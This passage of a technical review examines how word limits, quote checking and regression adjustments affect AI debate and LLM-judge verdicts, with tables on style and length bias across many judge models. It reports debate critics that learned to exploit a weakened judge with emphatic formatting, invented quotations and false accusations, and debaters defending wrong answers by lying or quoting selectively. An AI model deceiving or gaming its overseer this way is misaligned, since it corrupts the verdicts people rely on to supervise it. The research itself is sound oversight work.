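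The limits also made the comparison with consultancy fairer. Two debaters who each write up to 150 words in each of three rounds produce at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues allowed the single consultant 300 words per round, for the same total. Without this equal limit, debate might have helped judges only by giving them more to read.

People may not need limits this tight. In a pilot with human judges, the researchers compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, using 32 questions and 578 judgements. In all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, so argument length can't have made a large difference. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest difference. If the judgements were split evenly between the two lengths, and between debate and consultancy, the margin of error on the difference would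 be about seven points. In an earlier survey of 16 judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.

### Quotes checked by software

A word limit controls how much a debater writes but not whether it is true. Khan and colleagues dealt with part of that problem by checking quotations. Debaters marked each quotation, and software searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. The researchers instructed judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

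The researchers tested how much the quotes mattered by running debates in which GPT-4 Turbo could use only quotes, only its own prose, or both. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with prose alone, because a debater defending a wrong answer could lie more easily in prose. The researchers still allowed both in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

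This result is a problem for a simple word limit, which counts evidence and commentary alike. A debater that has to cut 50 words would help the judge by cutting commentary, but a debater told to win will cut whatever persuades least.

Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters per turn, or about 125 words, of which at most 250 characters could be verified quotes. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8% of the story per round. The judge chose the number of rounds. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 per extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% would therefore gain from another round only if it raised that figure to about 83%. The researchers included the penalty because in an endless debate the debaters could reveal the whole story, and the judge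 would no longer depend on them.

Consultants had twice a debater's allowance per turn, as in the later study. Yet debates were only 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. Judges were still more accurate with debates, so extra reading can't explain debate's advantage in that experiment.

### Limits in later studies

Later debate studies have kept word limits, but they enforce them in different ways.

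| Study | Limit per speech | How the researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotes | Fixed allowance, with the judge choosing when to stop |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 70 to 150 words | Rejection of drafts outside the range |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | About 200 words | Instruction to the debaters |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 100 words | Instruction to the debaters |
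| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | 50, 100 or 150 words | Instruction and a penalty during training |

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose a 100-word budget to keep human judges' attention, not to address length bias. Later statistical adjustment can't help a judge who has stopped concentrating.

Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and rebuttals but not of the original solution, presumably because the number of steps in a proof depends on the problem. A critic that exceeded its limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. This penalty is softer than rejection, because a critic can still gain by overrunning if the extra words raise its chance of winning enough to outweigh the lost reward. Training progressed similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. This is mild evidence that 50 words were enough for these mathematics problems, although it rests on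 about one training run per limit.

Researchers can also limit the number of speeches. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges did no better or worse, and a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate. Those judges could see the programming or logic problem. Khan and colleagues, whose judges couldn't see the story, also found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, with GPT-3.5 Turbo becoming markedly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other and then respond.

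### When the correct side uses its space badly

Human judges in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read all of these cases and recorded what went wrong, often finding more than one cause.

In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence poorly. Often it left out a quote from the story that clearly supported its answer or refuted its opponent. Some debaters used their word budget to repeat quotes from earlier rounds. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct side hadn't answered its opponent adequately, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. Judges had missed or misread key evidence in 25%. These categories overlap.

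The 67% figure means that in about 8% of all debates, the judge reached the wrong verdict and the correct side used evidence poorly. A regression on length can't correct these verdicts, because it can't supply a quote that the judge never saw. A larger word budget might help a debater who found the right quote and ran out of room, but the researchers mostly describe debaters choosing quotes badly. The researchers knew the answer when they read the transcripts, so some quotes may have seemed more decisive to them than they would have to a judge.

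Michael and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human debaters. In 46% of mistaken verdicts, the debater defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Letting the judge decide when a debate ends saves time, but a judge who thinks the matter is settled won't ask for the reply that would change the verdict.

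### The same debate under a limit and under a regression

The main advantage of a word limit is that it produces an equal-length debate, whose outcome a regression can only estimate. If both sides write 150 words, nobody needs to know g to compare them at equal length, but the verdict applies only at that length.

| | Limits before judging | Regression after judging |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Both sides can make their case in the same space | The regression separates the effect of length from that of merit |
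| The arguments | Debaters write different ones | Unchanged |
| If the true answer needs more room | Part of the case never reaches the judge | The judge reads it, but the adjustment may remove the credit |
| What debaters can still exploit | Dense claims, selective quotes, emphatic wording | Any feature missing from the regression |
| Data needed | None to apply a limit, some to choose it well | Many verdicts on arguments of varied length |
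| Debates that have already happened | Of no use | Can adjust them |

False claims are often shorter than their refutations, which causes trouble for both methods. Suppose a dishonest debater can make a false claim in 20 words and an honest opponent needs 60 words to refute it. If each has 150 words, the dishonest debater can make seven false claims, and the honest debater can refute only two. The honest debater can choose the two most damaging claims, and refuting those may discredit the other five.

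Without a word limit, the honest debater can refute all seven in 420 words against its opponent's 140. Adjusting for length would then take away some of the credit for those refutations, but the judge would still have read them, and anyone who doubts the adjustment could go back to the original verdict. If a limit keeps a refutation out of the debate, neither the judge nor anyone reviewing the verdict can read it.

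The loss under a word limit is harder to measure for that reason. Kenton and colleagues consider it a real drawback but don't say how often it occurred.

Debaters also adapt to limits. Choosing the best of 16 drafts of similar length selects for persuasion per word, and some of that persuasion will come from presentation. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained with a 150-word limit began to use bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics also wrote in capitals, invented quotations and falsely accused the other model of misreading the problem. A quotation checker would have caught the invented quotations but not the false accusations, and debaters can use some bold type under any word limit.

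Quotation checking has a similar gap, because a verified quote is genuine but the next sentence of the story may reverse its meaning. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant could quote selectively because there was no opponent to object. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing sentence if it notices the omission and has words left.

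### Why a tight limit makes length bias hard to estimate

An analyst might want to apply a limit and then correct for whatever length difference remains. The difficulty is that a limit removes the variation in length that the regression depends on. For evenly matched debates, the standard error of the length coefficient is roughly

standard error of g = 2 / (√N × standard deviation of z)

where N is the number of debates. The formula assumes that each debate counts once and that length is unrelated to the other terms in the regression. Halving the spread in length differences therefore quadruples the number of debates needed for the same precision. The table shows how many it would take to estimate g to within about 0.4 either way.

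| How long the arguments are | Standard deviation of z | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both near 100 words, typically within 10 | 0.07 | 20,000 |
| No limit, averaging 150 words with a standard deviation of 50 | 0.24 | 1,800 |
| Each side randomly limited to 100 or 300 words | 0.35 | 800 |
| One side limited to 100 words and the other to 300, at random | 0.50 | 400 |

The last two rows assume that debaters use their full allowance. Even with 20,000 debates, the estimate in the first row would be suspect. When every debater aims for 100 words, one who writes 115 may have had an extra point to make, so the little variation in length that remains could be closely tied to content.

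Borrowing a coefficient from chatbot data doesn't safely solve this problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* includes a length term measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation could be 200 words among chatbot answers and 10 among capped arguments, so the same coefficient would mean very different effects per word.

### What a random word budget would show

In a randomised design, the experimenter assigns each debater a random word budget before the debate begins. A debater with a strong case is then no more likely to get 300 words than one with a weak case, which removes the main source of confounding in ordinary debates.

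Khan and colleagues' tournament was close to this design because the researchers, not the debaters, chose the word targets. Such ratings can be converted into a length coefficient, g. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 300-word version of a debater rated 70 Elo points above the 100-word version. That gap is 0.4 in log-odds, and the relative difference in length is 0.5, so g would be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

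The regression can code length as Liu and colleagues did in their detective debates, where the predictor was +1 if side A had the wordier argument, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. This predictor changes sign when the sides swap, as a debate regression requires, and it records the experimenters' manipulation rather than each side's word count. An analyst with random budgets should likewise use the assigned budget instead of the word count, since the count within a budget can still depend on content.

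Such a design needs many judgements to estimate the effect precisely. Liu and colleagues planned for five readers for each of 16 wordier debates, or 80 people, and the resulting interval for the effect was 23 percentage points wide. Model judges make more judgements affordable, but the money is better spent on new debates, because repeated readings of the same debate add much less information.

Random budgets don't make the extra words empty. A debater with 300 words will use some of them for further reasons, so the estimate includes the persuasive effect of those reasons as well as the effect of length itself. If the experimenter knows the correct answers, though, the design can reveal whether the extra room helps the truth. Here is an invented set of results:

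| Correct side's budget | Wrong side's budget | Log-odds for the correct side | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100 words | 0.6 | 65% |
| 300 words | 100 words | 1.5 | 82% |
| 100 words | 300 words | −0.1 | 48% |
| 300 words | 300 words | 0.8 | 69% |

An extra 200 words adds 0.9 for the correct side and 0.7 for the wrong side. Most of the gain therefore goes to the longer argument whether or not it is right, but when both sides get the extra words, the remaining 0.2 raises accuracy from 65% to 69%, an improvement that a 100-word limit would lose.

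A regression with a single length coefficient would estimate the average gain of 0.8 (g = 1.6). Subtracting that gain from the second row and adding it to the third gives 0.7 (67%) in both, which is halfway between the verdicts at 100 words each and at 300 words each. The adjustment works well here only because the budgets were random.

Detecting a gain in accuracy as small as four points would take about 1,100 debates at each of the two equal budgets.

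### A design that combines the two

Word limits and regression can compensate for each other's weaknesses if the experimenter uses a fixed limit for most debates and varies it at random in the rest. No published study appears to have combined them this way, but each part has a precedent.

1. In ordinary debates, both sides get the same word budget and a separate allowance for verified quotes. Software removes bold type and headings before the judge reads anything.
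2. The judge can ask for another round at a small cost, and both sides then get the same extra space. To guard against stopping too early, a judge who has just changed sides must hear one more round.
3. In a random sample of debates with known answers, each side's budget is 100 or 300 words by lot. These debates supply g and show whether more room helps the correct side.
4. For some of that sample, the experimenter also estimates g by the paired rendering of Xu and colleagues. The difference between the two estimates of g is roughly the part that comes from extra content.
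5. The analyst corrects the ordinary debates for the small differences in length that remain, and reports each verdict with and without the correction.

With equal word budgets, an error in g has little effect. Suppose one side writes 130 words and the other 110, so z is 0.083. With a g of 1.6, the correction is 0.13 in log-odds, which moves an even verdict by about three percentage points. If the true g is 0.8, the correction is too large by 0.07, or less than two points. If the arguments were 300 and 100 words long, the same error in g would make the correction too large by 0.4, or ten points near an even verdict.

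The randomised debates can also help to choose the ordinary word budget, if the experimenter tests more than two sizes. When both sides have the same budget, accuracy should rise with length while the extra words add evidence the judge can use, then level off or fall. The best limit is near the point where accuracy stops rising. The 90 to 120 words that suited most of Agarwal and Khanna's judges may be too few for a mathematical proof or a long story, which may need several times as many words as their short factual questions.

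## Differences between judges, question types and topics

A randomised experiment can give a trustworthy value for g, but that value is an average over the judges and questions in the experiment. If some judges reward a style and others penalise it, the average can be wrong for every judge.

### Two judges corrected with their average

Suppose one judge adds 1.5 to the log-odds that the more elaborate argument wins, and another subtracts 0.5. An analyst assumes that both judges have the average effect, +0.5, and subtracts it from the log-odds of each verdict. The table shows the log-odds and the chance that the elaborate argument wins in two debates against a terse one. The better argument has a merit advantage of 0.8.

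| Better argument | Judge's style effect | No correction | Average subtracted | Judge's own effect subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | +1.5 | 0.7 (67%) | 0.2 (55%) | −0.8 (31%) |
| Terse | −0.5 | −1.3 (21%) | −1.8 (14%) | −0.8 (31%) |
| Elaborate | +1.5 | 2.3 (91%) | 1.8 (86%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| Elaborate | −0.5 | 0.3 (57%) | −0.2 (45%) | 0.8 (69%) |

In the top row, the correction is too small, so the judge still picks the worse argument. In the bottom row, the correction makes a correct verdict wrong because it adds to the judge's existing bias, doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0.

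If both judges read every debate, averaging their corrected log-odds cancels the leftover errors of +1.0 and −1.0. Errors remain when each debate goes to only one judge, or when most judges on a panel are biased in the same direction.

### Fifteen judges on the same texts

Xu and colleagues measured this variation by giving their texts about the Moon to fifteen judge models. A pool is a set of 30 texts. The last two columns show how many of the five best texts the ranking recovered before and after correcting for elaboration.

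| Judge | Pools | Elaboration coefficient | Recovered before | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
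| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

The five cheap judges at the top gained 20 to 32 percentage points. The coefficients average 0.51, but only five of the fifteen are within 0.2 of that figure. Subtracting 0.51 from every judge's coefficient would make the bottom four judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro more biased. Thirteen of the coefficients are positive, so a panel of these judges would usually share a preference for elaboration, and adding members wouldn't remove it.

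The samples are small, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one pool. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, but the test could not have reached significance for any judge with five or fewer pools. Seven judges had recovered all the best texts without help, so a correction could not improve their rankings. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a coefficient of +0.46, which could still decide a debate between arguments of similar merit.

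The coefficients also depend on the prior, because this model can't separate style from merit using the verdicts alone. Comparing judges is reasonable, since all fifteen had the same prior and texts from the same design, but the individual values are not absolute measurements.

Llama's coefficient was +1.74 on a second set of texts, about Python and algorithms. Xu and colleagues compare this with +0.99 for the Moon texts and conclude that the bias was stronger on the new topic. However, their main table lists +1.78 for Llama on the Moon texts, which would mean that the topic made almost no difference.

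### Whether stronger judges are safe

Other studies also find less length bias in more capable judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), extra words changed 16 in 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, beyond those that would change by chance, and between 0 and 3 in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. But when the extra words were added to the better answer, all five of the 2026 judges counted as biased and neither of the two older ones did. Some recent judges may now penalize padding instead of rewarding it, which would require a correction with the opposite sign.

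A judge's bias on one feature is also a poor predictor of its bias on another. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred markdown (+0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1). Llama 3.3 70B favoured length and markdown about equally, and GPT-4o was close to neutral on both. An analyst therefore needs a separate estimate for each combination of judge and feature.

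Some apparent differences between judges come from the answers being judged. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), every judge tended to prefer the longer of two answers it had scored almost equally. But only three of eight judges still overrated chatbots with long answers after the study accounted for the chatbots' strength in human votes. For the other five, length may mostly have been a sign of a stronger chatbot.

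### People compared with models

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates about the same 100 pairs of claims. Debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on models. Accuracy fell most for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance.

This result is only indirect evidence about presentation, because the experiment didn't vary style and the 100-word limit on speeches left little difference in length. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Claude Sonnet 4 probably had many of the facts already, which can explain why a capable model gained little, but not why Gemma got so much worse. Gemma must have responded to something other than merit, perhaps confident wording or position, or it may have failed to follow the argument.

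The models also differed when the researchers instructed them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. A regression covering several judges should therefore include each judge's opinion before the debate, which is easy to collect. Without it, the analyst could attribute a verdict to style when the judge had only kept its initial opinion.

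People's preferences also differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate chatbot rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users. With the Bradley-Terry model, these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes. They conclude that most users' preferences differ greatly from the average. But some of these users had cast as few as 25 votes on up to 20 chatbots, so much of the disagreement could be noise. With Elo ratings, the average correlation rose to 0.43. Elo starts every chatbot at the same rating and adjusts it slightly after each vote, so a few results affect it less.

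### Subject, task and conversation depth

Compar:IA has enough votes to show whether style effects vary with the subject of the question. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted separate regressions for fourteen subjects. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 64% higher odds of winning in politics, 44% in law, 36% in health, 21% in science and technology, and 15% in education. The same method gave 22% across all subjects.

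The estimated effect was positive in every subject, but the 95% intervals are wide and three include zero. The difference between politics and law, for example, may not be real, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the subjects.

The kind of task matters more for some features than for others. The table shows the change in the odds per standard deviation, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero.

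| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Coding | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Summarising | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

Code blocks helped in coding and hurt in writing, and the effects roughly cancelled out in the pooled estimate of +0.8%. An analyst who used the pooled figure would conclude that code blocks don't matter and leave both effects uncorrected.

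Zilinskas and colleagues call these task results exploratory. They sorted the prompts with keyword rules that nobody had checked on this data, and about a third of the prompts fitted none of the named tasks. They also estimated five features for each of nine tasks without correcting for multiple tests, so about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

Formatting mattered less when the vote came after more than one exchange:

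| Feature | After one exchange | After several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

One possible explanation is that voters rely on bold type when they have little else to go on, and rely on it less once they have seen how each chatbot handles follow-up questions. If so, formatting should have less influence on a debate with several rounds than on a single exchange of arguments. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different goals or read more carefully. The pattern remained when the researchers let the effects vary by subject, so differences in subject are an unlikely explanation, but differences between users could still account for it. The finding also may not apply to a debate judge, who reads three finished rounds at once instead of asking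 the questions. An experiment could test whether extra rounds reduce the effect by randomly adding bold type to the same debates and having them judged after one round and after three.

### Interaction terms

A regression can let the effect of style depend on the situation by including an interaction term:

log-odds(A wins) = other terms + (g + u·m)·z

Here m is 1 for a conversation with several exchanges and 0 otherwise, and u is the change in the style effect when there are several exchanges. For bold type on Compar:IA, g is 0.263 and u is −0.191. The effect on the log-odds is therefore 0.263 after one exchange, or 30% higher odds, and 0.263 − 0.191 = 0.072 after several, or about 7% higher odds. To cover subjects or tasks, the analyst adds one such term for each.

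The variable m appears only in combination with z because both sides are in the same conversation, so its depth can't directly favour either of them.

Interactions require a lot of data to estimate. If half the debates are factual and half mathematical, the standard error of the difference between their style effects is twice that of the average effect. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many debates.

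### A coefficient for each judge

The equivalent for judges is to give judge r its own style coefficient and position effect:

log-odds(A wins before judge r) = (β_A − β_B) + d·t + g_r·z + k_r

If several judges read the same debates, we can compare their style effects without knowing the merit of either argument. In the two-judge example, the log-odds for the elaborate argument were 0.7 for one judge and −1.3 for the other when the terse argument was better. Merit is the same for both judges, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the difference of 2.0 is the difference between their style effects.

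The difference between two judges' style effects doesn't reveal either judge's own effect. Effects of +1.5 and −0.5 differ by the same amount as +2.5 and +0.5, and the second pair would fit the same verdicts if the elaborate argument had correspondingly less merit. If paired rendering establishes one judge's effect, however, the analyst can work out the other judges' effects from debates they have in common. If one of the judges is a person, the difference shows how much more the model responds to style than the person does. All of this assumes that the judges respond equally strongly to merit.

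### Partial pooling

Separate coefficients are unreliable for judges with few verdicts, while a single pooled coefficient ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the judges' true effects as varying around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and pulls each estimate towards that average according to how uncertain it is:

g_r = w_r · (judge r's own estimate) + (1 − w_r) · μ

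w_r = τ² / (τ² + e_r²)

where e_r is the standard error of the judge's own estimate. The coefficients in the fifteen-judge table have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, which can serve as rough values for μ and τ.

| Judge | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many verdicts | +1.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | +1.42 |
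| Few verdicts | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| No verdicts | – | – | 0 | +0.50 |

The method leaves the estimate for the judge with many verdicts nearly unchanged. It hardly corrects the judge with few verdicts until there is more evidence. It gives a new judge the average effect of 0.5, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to +1.9, so this correction is little better than a guess.

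The average, μ, should come from comparable judges. Pulling a new frontier model's estimate towards an average that includes Llama 3.1 8B would probably overcorrect the model, so the analyst should let μ depend on the judge's capability. Partial pooling can also work across subjects. It would pull the estimate for politics towards the overall 22%, with the strongest pull on subjects with few votes.

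### Judges that respond less to merit

Judges also differ in how strongly they react to merit. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the difference in strength by a sensitivity a_r for each judge:

log-odds(i beats j before judge r) = a_r · (β_i − β_j)

A judge with a_r near 0 decides almost at random, and the fit gives its verdicts little weight. In a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, the estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. On Chatbot Arena conversations, the model's ranking correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when it treated all judges alike. Simulations showed that ignoring differences between judges makes the stated margins of error too narrow, and that this gets worse with more data because the margins shrink around a biased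 estimate.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use almost the same model for judges that return probabilities. They prove that fitting one ordinary Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging the probabilities first, so the fit describes only an average judge. They also find that a single sensitivity for each judge is often enough to cover different aspects of quality.

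These models have no term for style, so if most of a panel shares a bias, the estimated strengths include it. If four judges favour length and a fifth doesn't, the fifth will often disagree with the resulting ranking, and the model will estimate that it has low sensitivity and give it less weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that a sensitive judge isn't necessarily correct, and they leave shared biases to future work.

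A debate regression needs both kinds of difference:

log-odds(A wins before judge r) = a_r · [(β_A − β_B) + d·t] + g_r·z + k_r

Style affects a judge's choices in proportion to g_r/a_r, the ratio of its style coefficient to its sensitivity to quality, rather than to g_r alone. Suppose the terse argument is better by 0.8 and the other argument has a style advantage of 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 and a style coefficient of 1 gives the terse argument a net score of 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 and chooses correctly. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a style coefficient of 0.5 gives it 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and chooses wrongly, even though its style coefficient is smaller.

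### Factual, mathematical and contested questions

None of these studies estimated style effects in debates separately for factual, mathematical and contested questions, so recommendations have to rest on indirect evidence.

Factual questions are the easiest to handle because experimenters can collect gold labels and write paired versions of known statements, as with the Moon texts. The main complication is that judges differ in which questions they can answer without help. When a judge can do so, style need not affect its verdict, so a small style coefficient on familiar facts may not hold for unfamiliar ones. An analyst should measure the coefficient on questions the judge gets wrong about half the time without help.

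For mathematical questions, differences in sensitivity may matter more than differences in style effects. Norman and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well 21 judges agreed with trusted labels. On MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, all the judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding and labels answers for correctness, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 5th place to 20th. The study's near-zero length correlations come from MT-Bench alone, so they don't show how these judges treat a long proof. The Compar:IA data don't settle this either, since none of the formatting effects for mathematics was clearly different from zero.

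Contested questions may have no correct answer, in which case the analyst can't estimate d or check whether a correction improves accuracy. Bold type had its largest estimated effect in politics, which is a reason for concern, but that estimate comes from people comparing chatbot answers rather than from AI judges. Judges can also disagree because they hold different values. If one side of an issue tends to argue at greater length, a judge-specific style coefficient could absorb some of that disagreement. It is safer to assign lengths at random and show each judge's verdict separately, with and without the correction, so that the disagreement stays visible.

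## Testing an adjustment against known answers and controlled rewrites

If style coefficients can vary by judge, topic and task, an analyst can adjust the same verdicts in many ways, and some of those adjustments will give conflicting results. The analyst can't choose the best one by how well the regression fits, because it fits the verdicts equally well whether the effect it subtracts is bias or merit. The choice requires outside evidence, and the table ranks four kinds from weakest to strongest.

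| Test | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another preference ranking | The adjusted judge's preferences are close to those of other voters | Whether the voters share the bias |
| Agreement with capability benchmarks | The adjusted ranking is close to measured ability | Whether any single verdict is better |
| Agreement with gold labels | Adjusted verdicts are right more often on these questions | Whether the gain depends on how length and truth are related in this data |
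| Response to controlled rewrites | The adjustment removes an effect of presentation on the judge | Whether the verdicts become more accurate |

Controlled rewrites come last because the experimenter changes the presentation and so knows what caused any change in the verdict. But they can't replace tests against known answers, because an adjustment can completely remove the effect of length and still make a judge less accurate.

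### Why agreement with voters proves little

Much of the evidence for AlpacaEval's length control was that it raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also like long answers, and a hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose length is unrelated to merit, but a certain amount of extra length adds 1.0 to an answer's log-odds of winning with a model judge and 0.6 with human voters.

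| Amount subtracted from the judge's log-odds | Length bias left | Gap between judge and voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The judge agrees most with the voters when the adjustment leaves it with the same bias they have. An adjustment that removes all of the judge's bias makes it agree with them less than no adjustment does.

People's votes can be a poor standard in other ways. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each quality separately greatly improved the models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. If the models were scored on agreement with those crowd workers, their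 improvement could be counted as a failure.

A method can also agree with voters fairly often without assessing content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the two answers alone, and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Agreement of 67% is therefore weak evidence that a judge has recognised merit, though the result doesn't prove that style caused those votes, because better answers may also look different.

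Two leaderboards may also agree more closely because both were adjusted in similar ways. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's ranking with four rankings from LMArena. Adjusting Compar:IA for formatting raised the correlation with all four, by between 0.008 and 0.072, although the interval for every increase included zero. The two larger increases were with LMArena's style-controlled rankings, so some of the extra agreement may come from applying similar corrections to both leaderboards.

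### Compar:IA and capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks avoid shared voter bias because they don't use preference votes. Zilinskas and colleagues matched the chatbots on Compar:IA with their scores on seven benchmarks, mostly in science, mathematics and coding. They accepted a match only when both sources had tested the same version of a model. The table shows Spearman correlations between the benchmark scores and three versions of the Compar:IA ranking.

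| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features | Change from formatting adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
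| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences is statistically clear. The seven results are not independent, because the benchmarks cover many of the same models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than if they were independent, when all seven would move in the same direction by chance only 1.6% of the time.

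The comparison also leaves out some of the models that moved most. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither model had a matching score on the Epoch index, the broadest of the benchmarks. Many people would find the new order more plausible, which is weak support for the adjustment because it depends on what they already believed about the models.

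Even a clear fall in these correlations wouldn't prove that the adjustment was wrong. People ask chatbots for recipes and career advice as well as mathematics, so the best ranking of their preferences needn't match a ranking of mathematical skill. The test is even weaker for debates because it applies to debaters' ratings, and a debater's skill at mathematics is little evidence of whether the judge reached the right verdict in a particular debate.

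### LLMBar, SummEval and Nectar

An analyst who has gold labels can check directly whether adjustment makes verdicts more accurate. Xu and colleagues did this on three existing datasets and got mixed results.

| Data | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor set | Agreement with gold labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual set | Agreement with gold labels | 0.63 | 0.80 |
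| LLMBar, Natural set | Agreement with gold labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries recovered | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Share of the best two answers recovered | 0.58 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o-mini judged 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar in both orders. A regression predicted the gold label from the judge's score and the differences in word count and markdown. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been in a test set. LLMBar's Neighbor and Manual sets contain worse answers designed to look attractive, while its Natural set contains ordinary pairs.

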